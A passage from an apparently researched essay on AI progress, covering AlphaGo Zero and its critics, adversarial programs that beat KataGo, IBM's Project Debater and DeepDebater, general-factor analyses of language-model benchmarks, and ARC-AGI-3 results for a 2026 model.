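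In Bayesian terms, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how likely AlphaGo Zero was if general AI needs many specialised parts. Hanson thought it quite likely, and he seems right about Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner. Watson also fits his view, since it used many scoring programs and had trouble in a new field. But AlphaZero appeared within two months, and anyone who expected each task to need its own tools would have had little reason to predict that. The general systems of 2026 don't fully settle the argument. They rest on one broad method, as Yudkowsky's side would expect, but they learned from a vast amount of human writing, the kind of human knowledge AlphaGo Zero had discarded.

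Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a prominent critic of claims about AI, disputed the description of AlphaGo Zero as a system that had started from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, lists what its designers had supplied:

- the rules and the layout of the board
- the tree search, which the program did not learn
- convolution, a network structure that recognises the same pattern wherever it occurs on the board
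- the use of the board's symmetries

In his view, the programs showed the value of building in the right structure. He also expected them to need retraining for a board of a different size, whereas a human could play on it right away. He thought one could safely conclude only that the method works for two-player games with no chance, no hidden information, and a winner and a loser. He contrasted these with charades and Diplomacy, a board game that depends on forming alliances. Both require players to work out what other people are thinking.

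MuZero addressed part of this criticism. Marcus had complained that DeepMind used different machinery for board games and Atari games, and MuZero played both. It also learned to predict what each move would lead to, whereas AlphaZero's search had relied on what Schrittwieser and colleagues call a "perfect simulator". But tree search and convolution were still built in. MuZero no longer consulted a simulator when it planned, but it still trained in one, because an Atari game is a program that anyone can run billions of times at almost no cost.

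Later uses of the method outside games mostly support Marcus on this point. In 2022, for example, DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers by recasting the problem as a game with exact moves and a score. Some language models that reason step by step also draw on this research, and they have improved most where a computer can check the answer. Persuasion suits the method much less well, because a program cannot hold ten years' worth of conversations with the same undecided voter and reset her opinions after each one.

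### Weak programs that beat strong ones

By the early 2020s the best Go programs were so much better than people that it was natural to say they understood the game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest freely available program. They trained an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, and its search could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

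The adversary won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Yet the adversary was a terrible player, and amateurs beat it. It won by leading KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger, and often estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it lost the ring. More search helped only somewhat. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of the time.

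One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to a small share of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it was back to 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three defences more thoroughly:

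- **More training on hand-made positions.** A new adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Its advantage shrank when KataGo searched more deeply. Another adversary used a larger ring to win 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even with very deep search.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The team trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the result, and repeated. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, but a fresh one won 81% of games against it at moderate search, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defence had.
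- **A different kind of network.** The team trained a strong Go program without convolution, in case convolution was the cause. A retrained adversary won 78% of games against it.

The defences did increase the computation needed for new attacks, and some attacks failed against deep search. Defending against any single known attack took little computation, but the programs didn't learn the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured, which a beginner can learn in a few minutes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

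A win rate measures how well a program does against the opponents it usually meets. It is good evidence of skill in such games, but poor evidence that the program has the concepts a person would need to play as well. People have blind spots too, and no one has trained an adversary on a fixed copy of a human Go champion to find them. Still, the result is a reason for caution about averages, including the average shift in opinion that persuasion experiments report. A system could move typical survey participants further than a champion debater does and still fail badly with someone trying to trip it up. Such failures would weaken an inference from persuasion to general understanding, but they would matter less for whether AI can sway a large population, since most people are not looking for its weaknesses.

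### Effects on players and governments

Professional Go survived, as chess had, but people began to play it differently. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human decisions changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these moves were better than earlier novelties.

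The improvement is probably real, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from independent thought. Many professionals now study with programs such as KataGo, and players who copy KataGo will score higher on any measure that uses its choices as the standard. A player may also have learned a move from a machine even if the move is new in human games.

Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo in Seoul, retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

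The largest social effect came through governments. Two days after the match ended, South Korea announced that it would invest 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, in AI over five years. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo had beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States and spurred its space programme. The victory seems to have made both governments more willing to spend, though China would surely have had an AI policy without Go, and South Korea had been preparing its programme before the match. Both governments treated the victory as a sign of further advances in AI, and the money they committed as a result may have brought those advances slightly sooner.

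## IBM's debating system, 2011 to 2021

While DeepMind was removing human knowledge from its game programs, IBM was working on debate, which has no agreed way to keep score. In 2011, the year Watson won *Jeopardy!*, Noam Slonim of IBM's laboratory in Haifa, Israel, proposed that the company's next public challenge be a debate with people. IBM began work on the system, which it named Project Debater, the following year. Project Debater lost its most prominent debate, in 2019, and never became a general system. By 2025, general language models that had not been built for debate could apparently do it better.

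### Why IBM chose debating

IBM's motive was partly commercial. According to iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* (2019), the project's manager, Ranit Aharonov, said that out-debating people was "not really an interesting goal". She wanted a target distant enough to force the team to find new ways to locate relevant information in large amounts of text and organise it for decision-makers. IBM had a reason to play down winning after the loss, but it had described Debater as a decision aid since first showing the system in public in June 2018.

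Debating also differs from the contests that machines had already won. In *An autonomous debating system*, the *Nature* paper on the finished system, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) argue that those contests lie in the "comfort zone" of AI. Such contests have a clear winner and well-defined moves, which Deep Blue and AlphaZero relied on. A program can also win with moves that no human understands, and developers often have plenty of structured data, such as complete records of human games.

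Debating offers none of these advantages. Audiences disagree about who won, and a program could not search through everything it might say next, even with a perfect judge to consult. Unlike a move in Go, an argument is unlikely to succeed if it baffles people. Nobody had nearly as many records of debates as a learning program would need.

### How Debater composed a speech

IBM used a simplified form of the parliamentary debating practised at universities. Both sides learn the motion 15 minutes before they start. They take turns to give an opening speech of up to four minutes, a second speech of the same length and a two-minute summary. The audience votes on the motion before and after, and the side that gains more votes wins.

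Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single neural network could do all this, so they divided the work among four modules. Debater used these modules in 2019 to defend the motion "We should subsidize preschool".

The first module, argument mining, searches some 400 million newspaper articles, which IBM's software had already split into sentences and indexed. Given the motion, it retrieves sentences likely to contain an argument about preschool. Neural networks then estimate how likely each one is to be a relevant claim (a short statement that takes a side) or relevant evidence (a sentence, such as a research finding, that bears on whether a claim is true). Other classifiers work out which side each sentence supports, and a mistake at this step could make Debater argue for its opponent.

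This module presumably supplied two Australian items in Debater's opening speech. One was a 2013 study that linked preschool attendance to better results in numeracy, reading and spelling. The other was a remark by former prime minister Gough Whitlam that preschool did more than anything else to reduce inequalities of background. Debater dated the remark to 1973, although iTnews traced it to a 1972 speech.

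The second module is a store of arguments that recur in many debates. In the Scientific American podcast *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim told Amer that opponents of a ban on alcohol and opponents of a ban on organ sales can both warn that a black market will emerge. That argument doesn't fit a ban on internet cookies, so the system can't use it whenever a motion contains the word "ban". A classifier selects the groups of stored arguments that suit the motion. People wrote the stored texts or edited ones that software had extracted, and the texts also included quotations and analogies. MPR News (2019) transcribed a passage from Debater that included questions about what its opponents wanted and whether they would prefer to have poor people on their doorsteps. Those questions would fit almost any debate about helping the poor, so they probably came from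 this store.

Before the opponent speaks, the rebuttal module lists claims that the other side might make, using both the mined articles and the stored arguments, and pairs them with possible answers. During the speech, IBM's speech recognition transcribes the opponent's words, and the module checks which of the listed claims have come up. Debater's opponent in 2019, Harish Natarajan, argued that the subsidy money could do more good elsewhere. This argument applies to nearly any subsidy, so a reply could have been ready in advance. When an opponent says something that isn't on the list, the module has little to use except stock replies to loaded words such as "harmful".

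The last module assembles the speech. It discards redundant arguments, groups the rest by meaning, and gives each group a theme, such as poverty. It then picks a varied set of good arguments for each theme, rephrases them slightly to read smoothly, and puts them into a template with one paragraph per theme. A synthetic voice reads the speech aloud.

Debater mostly selected and arranged sentences that people had written. Slonim and colleagues measured where its words came from across 78 motions. Mined articles supplied 42%, stored arguments 27% and stock phrases 18%. Rebuttal accounted for less than 14%, a small share for a debating system.

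### The debates of 2018 and 2019

IBM first showed Debater to journalists in San Francisco in June 2018. It argued for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli national champion, and then for greater use of telemedicine against Dan Zafrir, another Israeli debater. According to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, the company picked the motions from a curated list, though it had not trained the system on them.

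Sources disagree about the results. Amer reports that Debater changed nine people's minds about telemedicine, and Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports one win and one near tie for 2018. But according to a press summary of the *Nature* paper, published on Nature Asia, the system had yet to win a debate. The disagreement hardly matters, because only about 50 journalists were in the room and a few votes could have changed either result.

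The 2019 debate had an audience of about 800. Natarajan had been European champion in 2012 and a grand finalist at the world championships in 2016. IBM again chose the motion, taking one from its test set that seemed likely to produce a meaningful debate (IBM Research, 2019). Before the speeches, 79% of the audience supported preschool subsidies and 13% opposed them. Afterwards, 62% supported them and 30% opposed them, so Natarajan won because his side had gained 17 percentage points.

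Slonim and colleagues point out that the first vote put Debater at a disadvantage. Only 21% of the audience did not already agree with it, compared with 87% for Natarajan. To match his gain, Debater would have had to convert about four-fifths of that 21%. This limited how much Debater could gain, but it doesn't explain why its side lost support. A popular position may well lose support whenever an audience hears a good case against it, whoever is defending it, and one debate can't separate the effect of the speakers from the effect of the motion.

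The audience also voted on which speaker had better enriched their knowledge, and almost 60% chose Debater, against 20% for Natarajan (Synced, 2019). Slonim told Amer that the same thing had happened in almost all of Debater's contests with people, and that it was not very surprising. He conceded afterwards that connecting with people and convincing them was "human territory" (AIwire, *What Will IBM's AI Debater Learn from Its Loss?*). Debater lost in 2019 even though the audience found it more informative, whereas the AI in the 2026 test against elite debaters seems to have won in large part because it made so many checkable claims.

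In November 2019 IBM took the system to the Cambridge Union, a student debating society in England. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, reports that members of the public had submitted more than 1,100 arguments about whether AI would do more harm than good. Debater sorted them into 570 on one side and 511 on the other, removed the irrelevant ones, and reduced each side to five themes. It then opened the debate for both sides, rather than competing against a person, and teams of people took over. It put at least one argument on the wrong side, using a point about bias in favour of AI. In Kahn's account, 52.1% of the audience rejected the claim that AI would do more harm than good. Since Debater had spoken for both sides, the vote could not show whether it had persuaded anyone.

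### The tests on 78 motions

A live debate before a large, impartial audience is hard to arrange even once, so Slonim and colleagues also tested the system on paper. They chose 78 motions and collected up to nine opening speeches on each:

- one by Debater
- two by other fully automatic systems, including GPT-2, a language model from the company OpenAI that the team had trained further on speeches
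- four that software had pieced together from separate arguments, some of which people had written or checked
- two by expert human debaters

Fifteen online reviewers read each speech without knowing where it came from. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for the motion. Debater scored significantly higher than every other automatic system and every pieced-together speech. Its average was close to the human experts' average but significantly lower.

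In the second test, twenty reviewers read an opening speech by Debater, a reply by a human expert and a further speech by Debater, then rated whether Debater had given "a decent performance". Its average score was at least 4 on 50 of the 78 motions (64%) and above the neutral score of 3 on 75.

This is a fairly low standard. The test had no human debater in Debater's position for comparison, only controls such as a second speech that Debater had written for a different motion. The human expert was also replying to another person's opening speech, not to Debater's. The results support the conclusion that Debater could usually make relevant points for several minutes and respond to some of what it heard, but not that it debated at expert level.

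Debater's failures show how much it depended on what journalists had written. In a further set of 36 motions, its three speeches totalled 1,496 words on average for the best-rated motions and 793 for the worst-rated. The largest gap was in mined material. Debater produced less when newspapers had published little on a topic or when it was not confident enough in what it found. In a debate about artificial insemination, it produced arguments about livestock. On a motion against subsidising athletes, it focused on the damage that sport does to their health and only partly addressed the subsidies.

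### What people concluded

In 2018 IBM Research called Debater part of an effort to develop "broad AI" that learns across disciplines, though IBM did not claim to have built general intelligence. IBM Research also suggested that Debater could become a fact-based sounding board free of human bias. This was doubtful from the start, because newspaper articles have biases of their own. Slonim later told Amer that the system might be sensitive to bias in its data, and that a very lopsided count of arguments would at least reveal that bias. The World Economic Forum's *This AI has been debating real humans* (2018) predicted that sales teams and trial lawyers would sharpen their arguments by practising against such a machine.

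Some journalists connected the system to wider progress. Scientific American concluded in 2021 that machine learning was starting to move beyond the defined rules of chess and Go. AIwire, however, had taken the 2019 defeat as a sign that AI still lacked the common sense that people acquire early in life.

An argumentation researcher, the only academic at the 2018 event, gave the most detailed caution in The Conversation. The researcher was impressed that the machine could produce a coherent four-minute speech, but noticed that it drifted between themes and that its rebuttal sounded increasingly repetitive. It handled the structure of arguments only in a rudimentary way and could not adapt its language to the audience. The researcher concluded that AI was as far from out-debating people as Roman experiments with steam were from the industrial revolution.

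This forecast was far too pessimistic, since AI surpassed elite debaters at persuasion by text only eight years later. But the comparison to Roman steam toys was better than its author could have known, because the systems that won in 2026 did not descend from Project Debater, just as the engines of the industrial revolution did not descend from those toys.

Slonim and colleagues made a similar mistake when they presumed that a single system trained end to end could not readily take on a task as complex as debating, and that real progress would require "novel paradigms". They were right that the methods used for games would not be enough. But they submitted their paper in May 2020, the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-3, a much larger successor to the model their system had just beaten. The new paradigm had therefore arrived before *Nature* published the paper. Language models could learn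 from ordinary text of every kind, so they did not need millions of recorded debates.

### What became of the parts

IBM split Debater into separate services rather than developing it into a broader system. By October 2021, it was offering 12 services based on the project, free to academics and under licence to businesses (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2021, *Project Debater APIs*). One detects evidence in a text, for example, and another classifies an argument as for or against a proposition.

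The team focused most on Key Point Analysis, which reduces thousands of comments to a short list of points and counts how many sentences make each point. IBM applied it to its 2020 staff survey, in which more than 300,000 employees had written over 550,000 sentences. IBM also used it to summarise arguments from the public for a television debate series and for the 2021 Grammy Awards. These uses were close to the decision support that Aharonov had described, but none of them required the system to out-argue anyone.

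By then, the system already used general language models. Most of the classifiers that Bar-Haim and colleagues describe are versions of BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018. IBM adapted it to each task with labelled examples for that task, including 200,000 for detecting evidence and 400,000 for telling the two sides apart. IBM still decided how to divide debating into separate tasks, but it used the same general model for many of them.

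*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), which Slonim co-wrote, compared speeches from the *Nature* evaluation with new ones by GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI. The team gave GPT-4.1 only a few sentences of instructions and asked it to write 600-word opening speeches on the same topics. Five language models judged the speeches, and all five rated GPT-4.1's above those of the human experts.

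Only language models rated the new speeches, so this is weaker evidence than the original test. These judges had agreed well with human reviewers about which of the older speeches were better. They also marked the old machine-written speeches more harshly than people had, so they do not simply favour machines. But language models tend to reward polished style, and GPT-4.1 had written tidy paragraphs, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking.

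### DeepDebater

Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) went further in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, using a general model to conduct whole debates. Their system, DeepDebater, takes part in American policy debate, a school and college format in which two teams give a total of eight speeches and question each other between speeches. One team proposes a detailed plan and the other attacks it. Both rely on "cards", long quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a one-line summary of what it is supposed to prove.

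DeepDebater divides the work much as IBM's system did. One group of software agents writes the plan, others document the problem and argue that the plan would solve it, and others look for harmful side effects or a better alternative. Within a group, one agent proposes an argument and searches more than three million evidence cards that human debaters have used in tournaments. Another agent reviews the result, and they repeat the cycle until the reviewer approves it or they reach the round limit. For each new speech, the agents receive a transcript of the debate so far.

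Unlike the components of IBM's system, the agents all run on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, with different instructions. IBM needed a separate classifier, with its own labelled data, to tell which side a sentence supported. A general language model can do that, write the speech and answer the other team. Slonim and colleagues were partly right, because dividing up the task still seems useful, but the parts no longer have to be developed separately.

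Roush and colleagues had five experienced coaches compare three of DeepDebater's arguments with three by human debaters, without knowing which were which, and ran the comparison three times. On a five-point scale, DeepDebater averaged 4.32 for quality against 3.65 for the human arguments, and 4.81 against 4.05 for how faithfully the summaries matched the quotations. The team also simulated 20 debates between DeepDebater and cases that people had written. A language model acting as judge gave DeepDebater 17 wins.

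Neither test justifies the word "superpersuasive" in the paper's title. Three arguments are a very small sample. In the simulated debates, the opponent was a written case rather than a champion responding live, and a model picked the winner. When other models judged the same 20 debates, the reported win rates were 80% and 83%, though no whole number of wins out of 20 gives 83%. Roush and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, as the audience vote in Natarajan's debate had. The evidence that AI can out-persuade expert debaters comes from later experiments.

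DeepDebater is better evidence of how much easier the task had become. A large research team at IBM had worked on Project Debater for more than six years. Roush and colleagues built their system from a commercial model and freely available software, and invited readers to run it on their own computers. General models had learned to debate along with much else, with little if any contribution from IBM's system. Anyone who had followed only Project Debater, from its defeat in 2019 to its dismantling by 2021, would have had almost no warning of this.

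## Language models and the line between narrow and general, 2019 to 2026

The models that overtook Project Debater learned to argue as a by-product of learning to predict text, which changes what researchers can infer from a persuasion result.

### How one model came to do many tasks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares this forecast with real text and adjusts the model to reduce a penalty:

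penalty = −log p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Developers repeat this calculation over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

Nobody tells a language model which skills to learn, but it needs many of them to predict text well. Finishing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" takes geography, finishing a worked sum takes arithmetic, and continuing the transcript of a debate takes some idea of how one speaker would answer another. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could try to translate and summarize text without special training for either task, though it usually didn't do them well.

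GPT-3 followed in 2020 with more than 100 times as many adjustable numbers. It could often pick up a task from a few examples typed before the question, which researchers call few-shot learning. A user might type three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern. The model's adjustable numbers do not change during this process, so it needs no labelled data of the kind IBM had used for its classifiers.

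A model fresh from this training only continues text. If a user types a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training teaches it to answer instead. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, people wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They also ranked several of its answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then adjusted the first model to produce answers the second would rate highly. Reviewers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many adjustable numbers. Most of the skills seem to have come from predicting text, and post-training made them easier to use.

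A persuasion score for a language model measures one skill of a system that already does many tasks. The score can't be a sign that general systems are coming, because they exist now. At most it helps to show how capable they are becoming, and evaluators can test their other skills directly. The case for treating persuasion as an indicator therefore depends on whether the score adds anything to those tests.

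### Mitchell's argument and Ngo's reply

When GPT-3 was new, many people doubted that it was general in any important sense. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, pointed out that people had hailed Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 in turn as steps towards more general AI. She thought all three claims repeated the first-step fallacy that Dreyfus had described. In her view, narrow and general intelligence do not lie on one continuum, and the obstacle between them has always been common sense, which includes both a vast knowledge of the world and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations.

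Mitchell gave two reasons why success on a test can mislead. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that produce the right answers for the wrong reasons and fail when conditions change. Researchers also name tests after the ability they hope to measure, so a program that does well on a "reading comprehension" test appears to comprehend what it reads. According to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she also said in a talk that people describe a program that extracts information from a text as "reading" it, and then assume that it reads much as a person does.

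Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed in an online reply that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning. He also turned Moravec's observation around, arguing that if chess and Go had proved easy for machines, people should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics would too.

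*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* tried to quantify the disagreement. The reviewer guessed that chess amounts to 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 to 1%. By these guesses, GPT-3 is two orders of magnitude below general intelligence and three above chess. But placing all three on one scale assumes the continuum that Mitchell denied.

Events have supported Ngo's view of GPT-3. Developers extended the same method with more data, computing power and post-training, which led to the general systems of 2026. Mitchell had not ruled this out, describing it as an open debate whether larger networks and more data would be enough or something more fundamental was missing. Her warning was right about Deep Blue and Watson, which contributed little to later general AI.

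GPT-3 was mediocre at many tasks, whereas those two machines had each beaten champions at one. In this case at least, mediocre ability across many tasks was a better sign of what was coming than a victory over experts. This counts against using expert-level persuasion as an indicator of broader disruption, because anyone who had waited for an AI to beat a champion would have overlooked GPT-3.

### Whether abilities rise together

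If the same progress improves both persuasion and other abilities, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on unrelated tests. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests were correlated. He proposed a single underlying quantity, which he called g.

Researchers look for such a quantity with factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations among many tests by a few hidden factors. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance (the spread between models) as possible. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures this share:

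(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Twelve unrelated tests would give about 8%. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.5, roughly the human figure, would give 54%.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and reading. The models came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor. But one factor alone fitted the data poorly, so they had to add a smaller one for knowledge and reading. They also had no spatial tests, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

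Other samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the first component captured about half the variance across a much more varied set of benchmarks, including computer use and video. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models.

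In a separate analysis covering models up to late 2025, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Squaring that gives 0.53, so ranks on one benchmark typically account for about half the variation in ranks on another. Epoch AI also combines 41 benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Studies have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single general factor with earlier work by Burnell and colleagues, who found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number depends partly on which tests researchers include and partly on their statistical rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

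Improvement over time may be inflating all these correlations. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample that covers many years will show a strong general factor even if models released around the same time have quite different strengths. To correct for this, researchers estimate how fast scores on each benchmark rise with release date, subtract that trend, and analyse what remains.

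In Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which covered 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many?*, used 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Some configurations were the same model at different effort settings. The first factor's share of the tests' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of this drop is very uncertain, and Zhu's interval includes zero. A large general factor remained in both samples, so the passage of time can't be the whole explanation.

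Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, such as professional assignments and multi-step tool use, measure something separate, and found that they did not form their own factor. A simple average of the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in scores on a held-out work benchmark. Three factors predicted 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

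If persuasion is like the work benchmarks, a persuasion score would add little to what a model's other scores already show about its general ability. This is a guess, because none of these studies appears to have included a persuasion test, but larger models do tend to be more persuasive.

### Why correlation does not show that one skill causes another

Scores on persuasion and mathematics can rise together across models because some developers spend more on both, even if neither skill helps the other. Suppose four models, each from a different developer, score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on persuasion and 30, 50, 70 and 90 on mathematics, a perfect correlation. Suppose also that every developer has separate teams for the two skills, and that richer developers spend more on both. If the second developer then spends more on persuasion alone, its model might rise from 40 to 60 on persuasion and stay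 at 50 on mathematics.

Krakauer applies a distinction from psychology to this problem. A general factor may be only a statistical summary of scores that rise together, or it may be a real capacity that makes them rise together. A shared design could produce such a capacity in language models, whereas shared training data or the general improvement of later models would produce only the statistical pattern.

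Epoch AI describes the alternatives as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve across the board because developers pay for all the abilities customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

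Epoch AI found a small hint of the contingent world in its second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". The highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. They were relatively good at operating a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

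The difference matters less for a forecast than it might seem. In the contingent world, better persuasion would not by itself imply better accounting or programming. But developers could still improve all three as long as they had the money and data, and a model that became good at many jobs through separate investments would disrupt work just as much as one whose skills all came from a single underlying ability. The speed of progress would then depend on investment, so developers' budgets would be a better indicator of it than any persuasion score.

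A direct way to tell the two worlds apart is to train a model on one skill and see whether others change. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, came fairly close to this by comparing how more than 4,000 open models with different kinds of post-training scored on six benchmarks. Their general factor rose reliably with model size. Models trained to follow instructions were much better at the part of instruction-following that the general factor did not explain, but they tended to be worse at the comparable part of a test of reasoning about stories.

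Hardy and colleagues suggest that the training may involve a trade-off, but the loss was much less consistent than the gain. They compared models that different people had already trained, so other differences between the models may be responsible. Many of the models were variants of the same few originals. The results fit a mixture of the two worlds, in which size improves most abilities together and post-training improves particular ones.

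### Uneven ability

A strong general factor does not mean that a model is equally good at everything, because correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If the mathematics test in the example became harder and all four models lost 25 points, its correlation with persuasion would still be perfect. A test on which every model scores zero has no variance, so it can't weaken the general factor, however important the missing skill may be. The studies also compared models with one another, not with people, so a general factor could be just as strong among models that were all useless.

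Language models have often had odd gaps in their abilities. In 2024, models that could write working software were known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which a young child can do correctly. They process text as tokens rather than individual letters, which makes spelling harder for them than it looks.

Krakauer looked for a pattern in such differences by removing the first component from the five benchmark scores. In the remaining variation, competition mathematics grouped with postgraduate science questions, and school arithmetic grouped with programming. Models that were unusually good at one pair tended to be unusually bad at the other. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general factor.

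This evidence is weaker than it appears. The five tests had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on some tests has to be below it on others. That alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25 among five tests, and Krakauer found −0.24. The way the tests paired up may still reflect real specialisation, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

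A language model's weaknesses can matter as much as its strengths in how much disruption it causes. Most jobs need several skills, and whether a system can work without a person may depend on its weakest one. A model could be more persuasive than a champion debater and still be a poor salesperson if it had no record of what it offered a customer the week before.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

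In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet objected to judging machines by their benchmark scores. As Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two people reach the same level at a new game, one after ten minutes and the other after ten years, the first is a much better learner. MuZero, which needed more than ten years' worth of play for each Atari game, would do badly by this standard.

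The foundation ARC Prize runs a series of tests based on this idea. It defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". ARC-AGI-3, its 2026 test, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished.

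In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's newest model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to the games:

- **The Standard harness** is the same for every company's models. It shows the model everything it needs to solve a game, but from one step to the next the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down.
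- **The Provider Adapter harness** uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work.

Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. At low reasoning effort, the gap was wider, at 17.5% versus 98.0%. Much of the shortfall on the Standard harness apparently came from Astra losing track of what it had learned about the games.

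Many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, a Provider Adapter score, with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledged making this mistake in its own coverage in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still a large improvement. The Standard score is the right one for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter score is more relevant to what people can do with Astra, because they can use it with its memory features switched on.

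Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. On its launch page, OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended. Counting actions also leaves out what a model learned before the first game. People bring a lifetime of experience too, but Astra has learned from far more text than anyone could read, so the test does not show whether Astra or people learn more efficiently overall.

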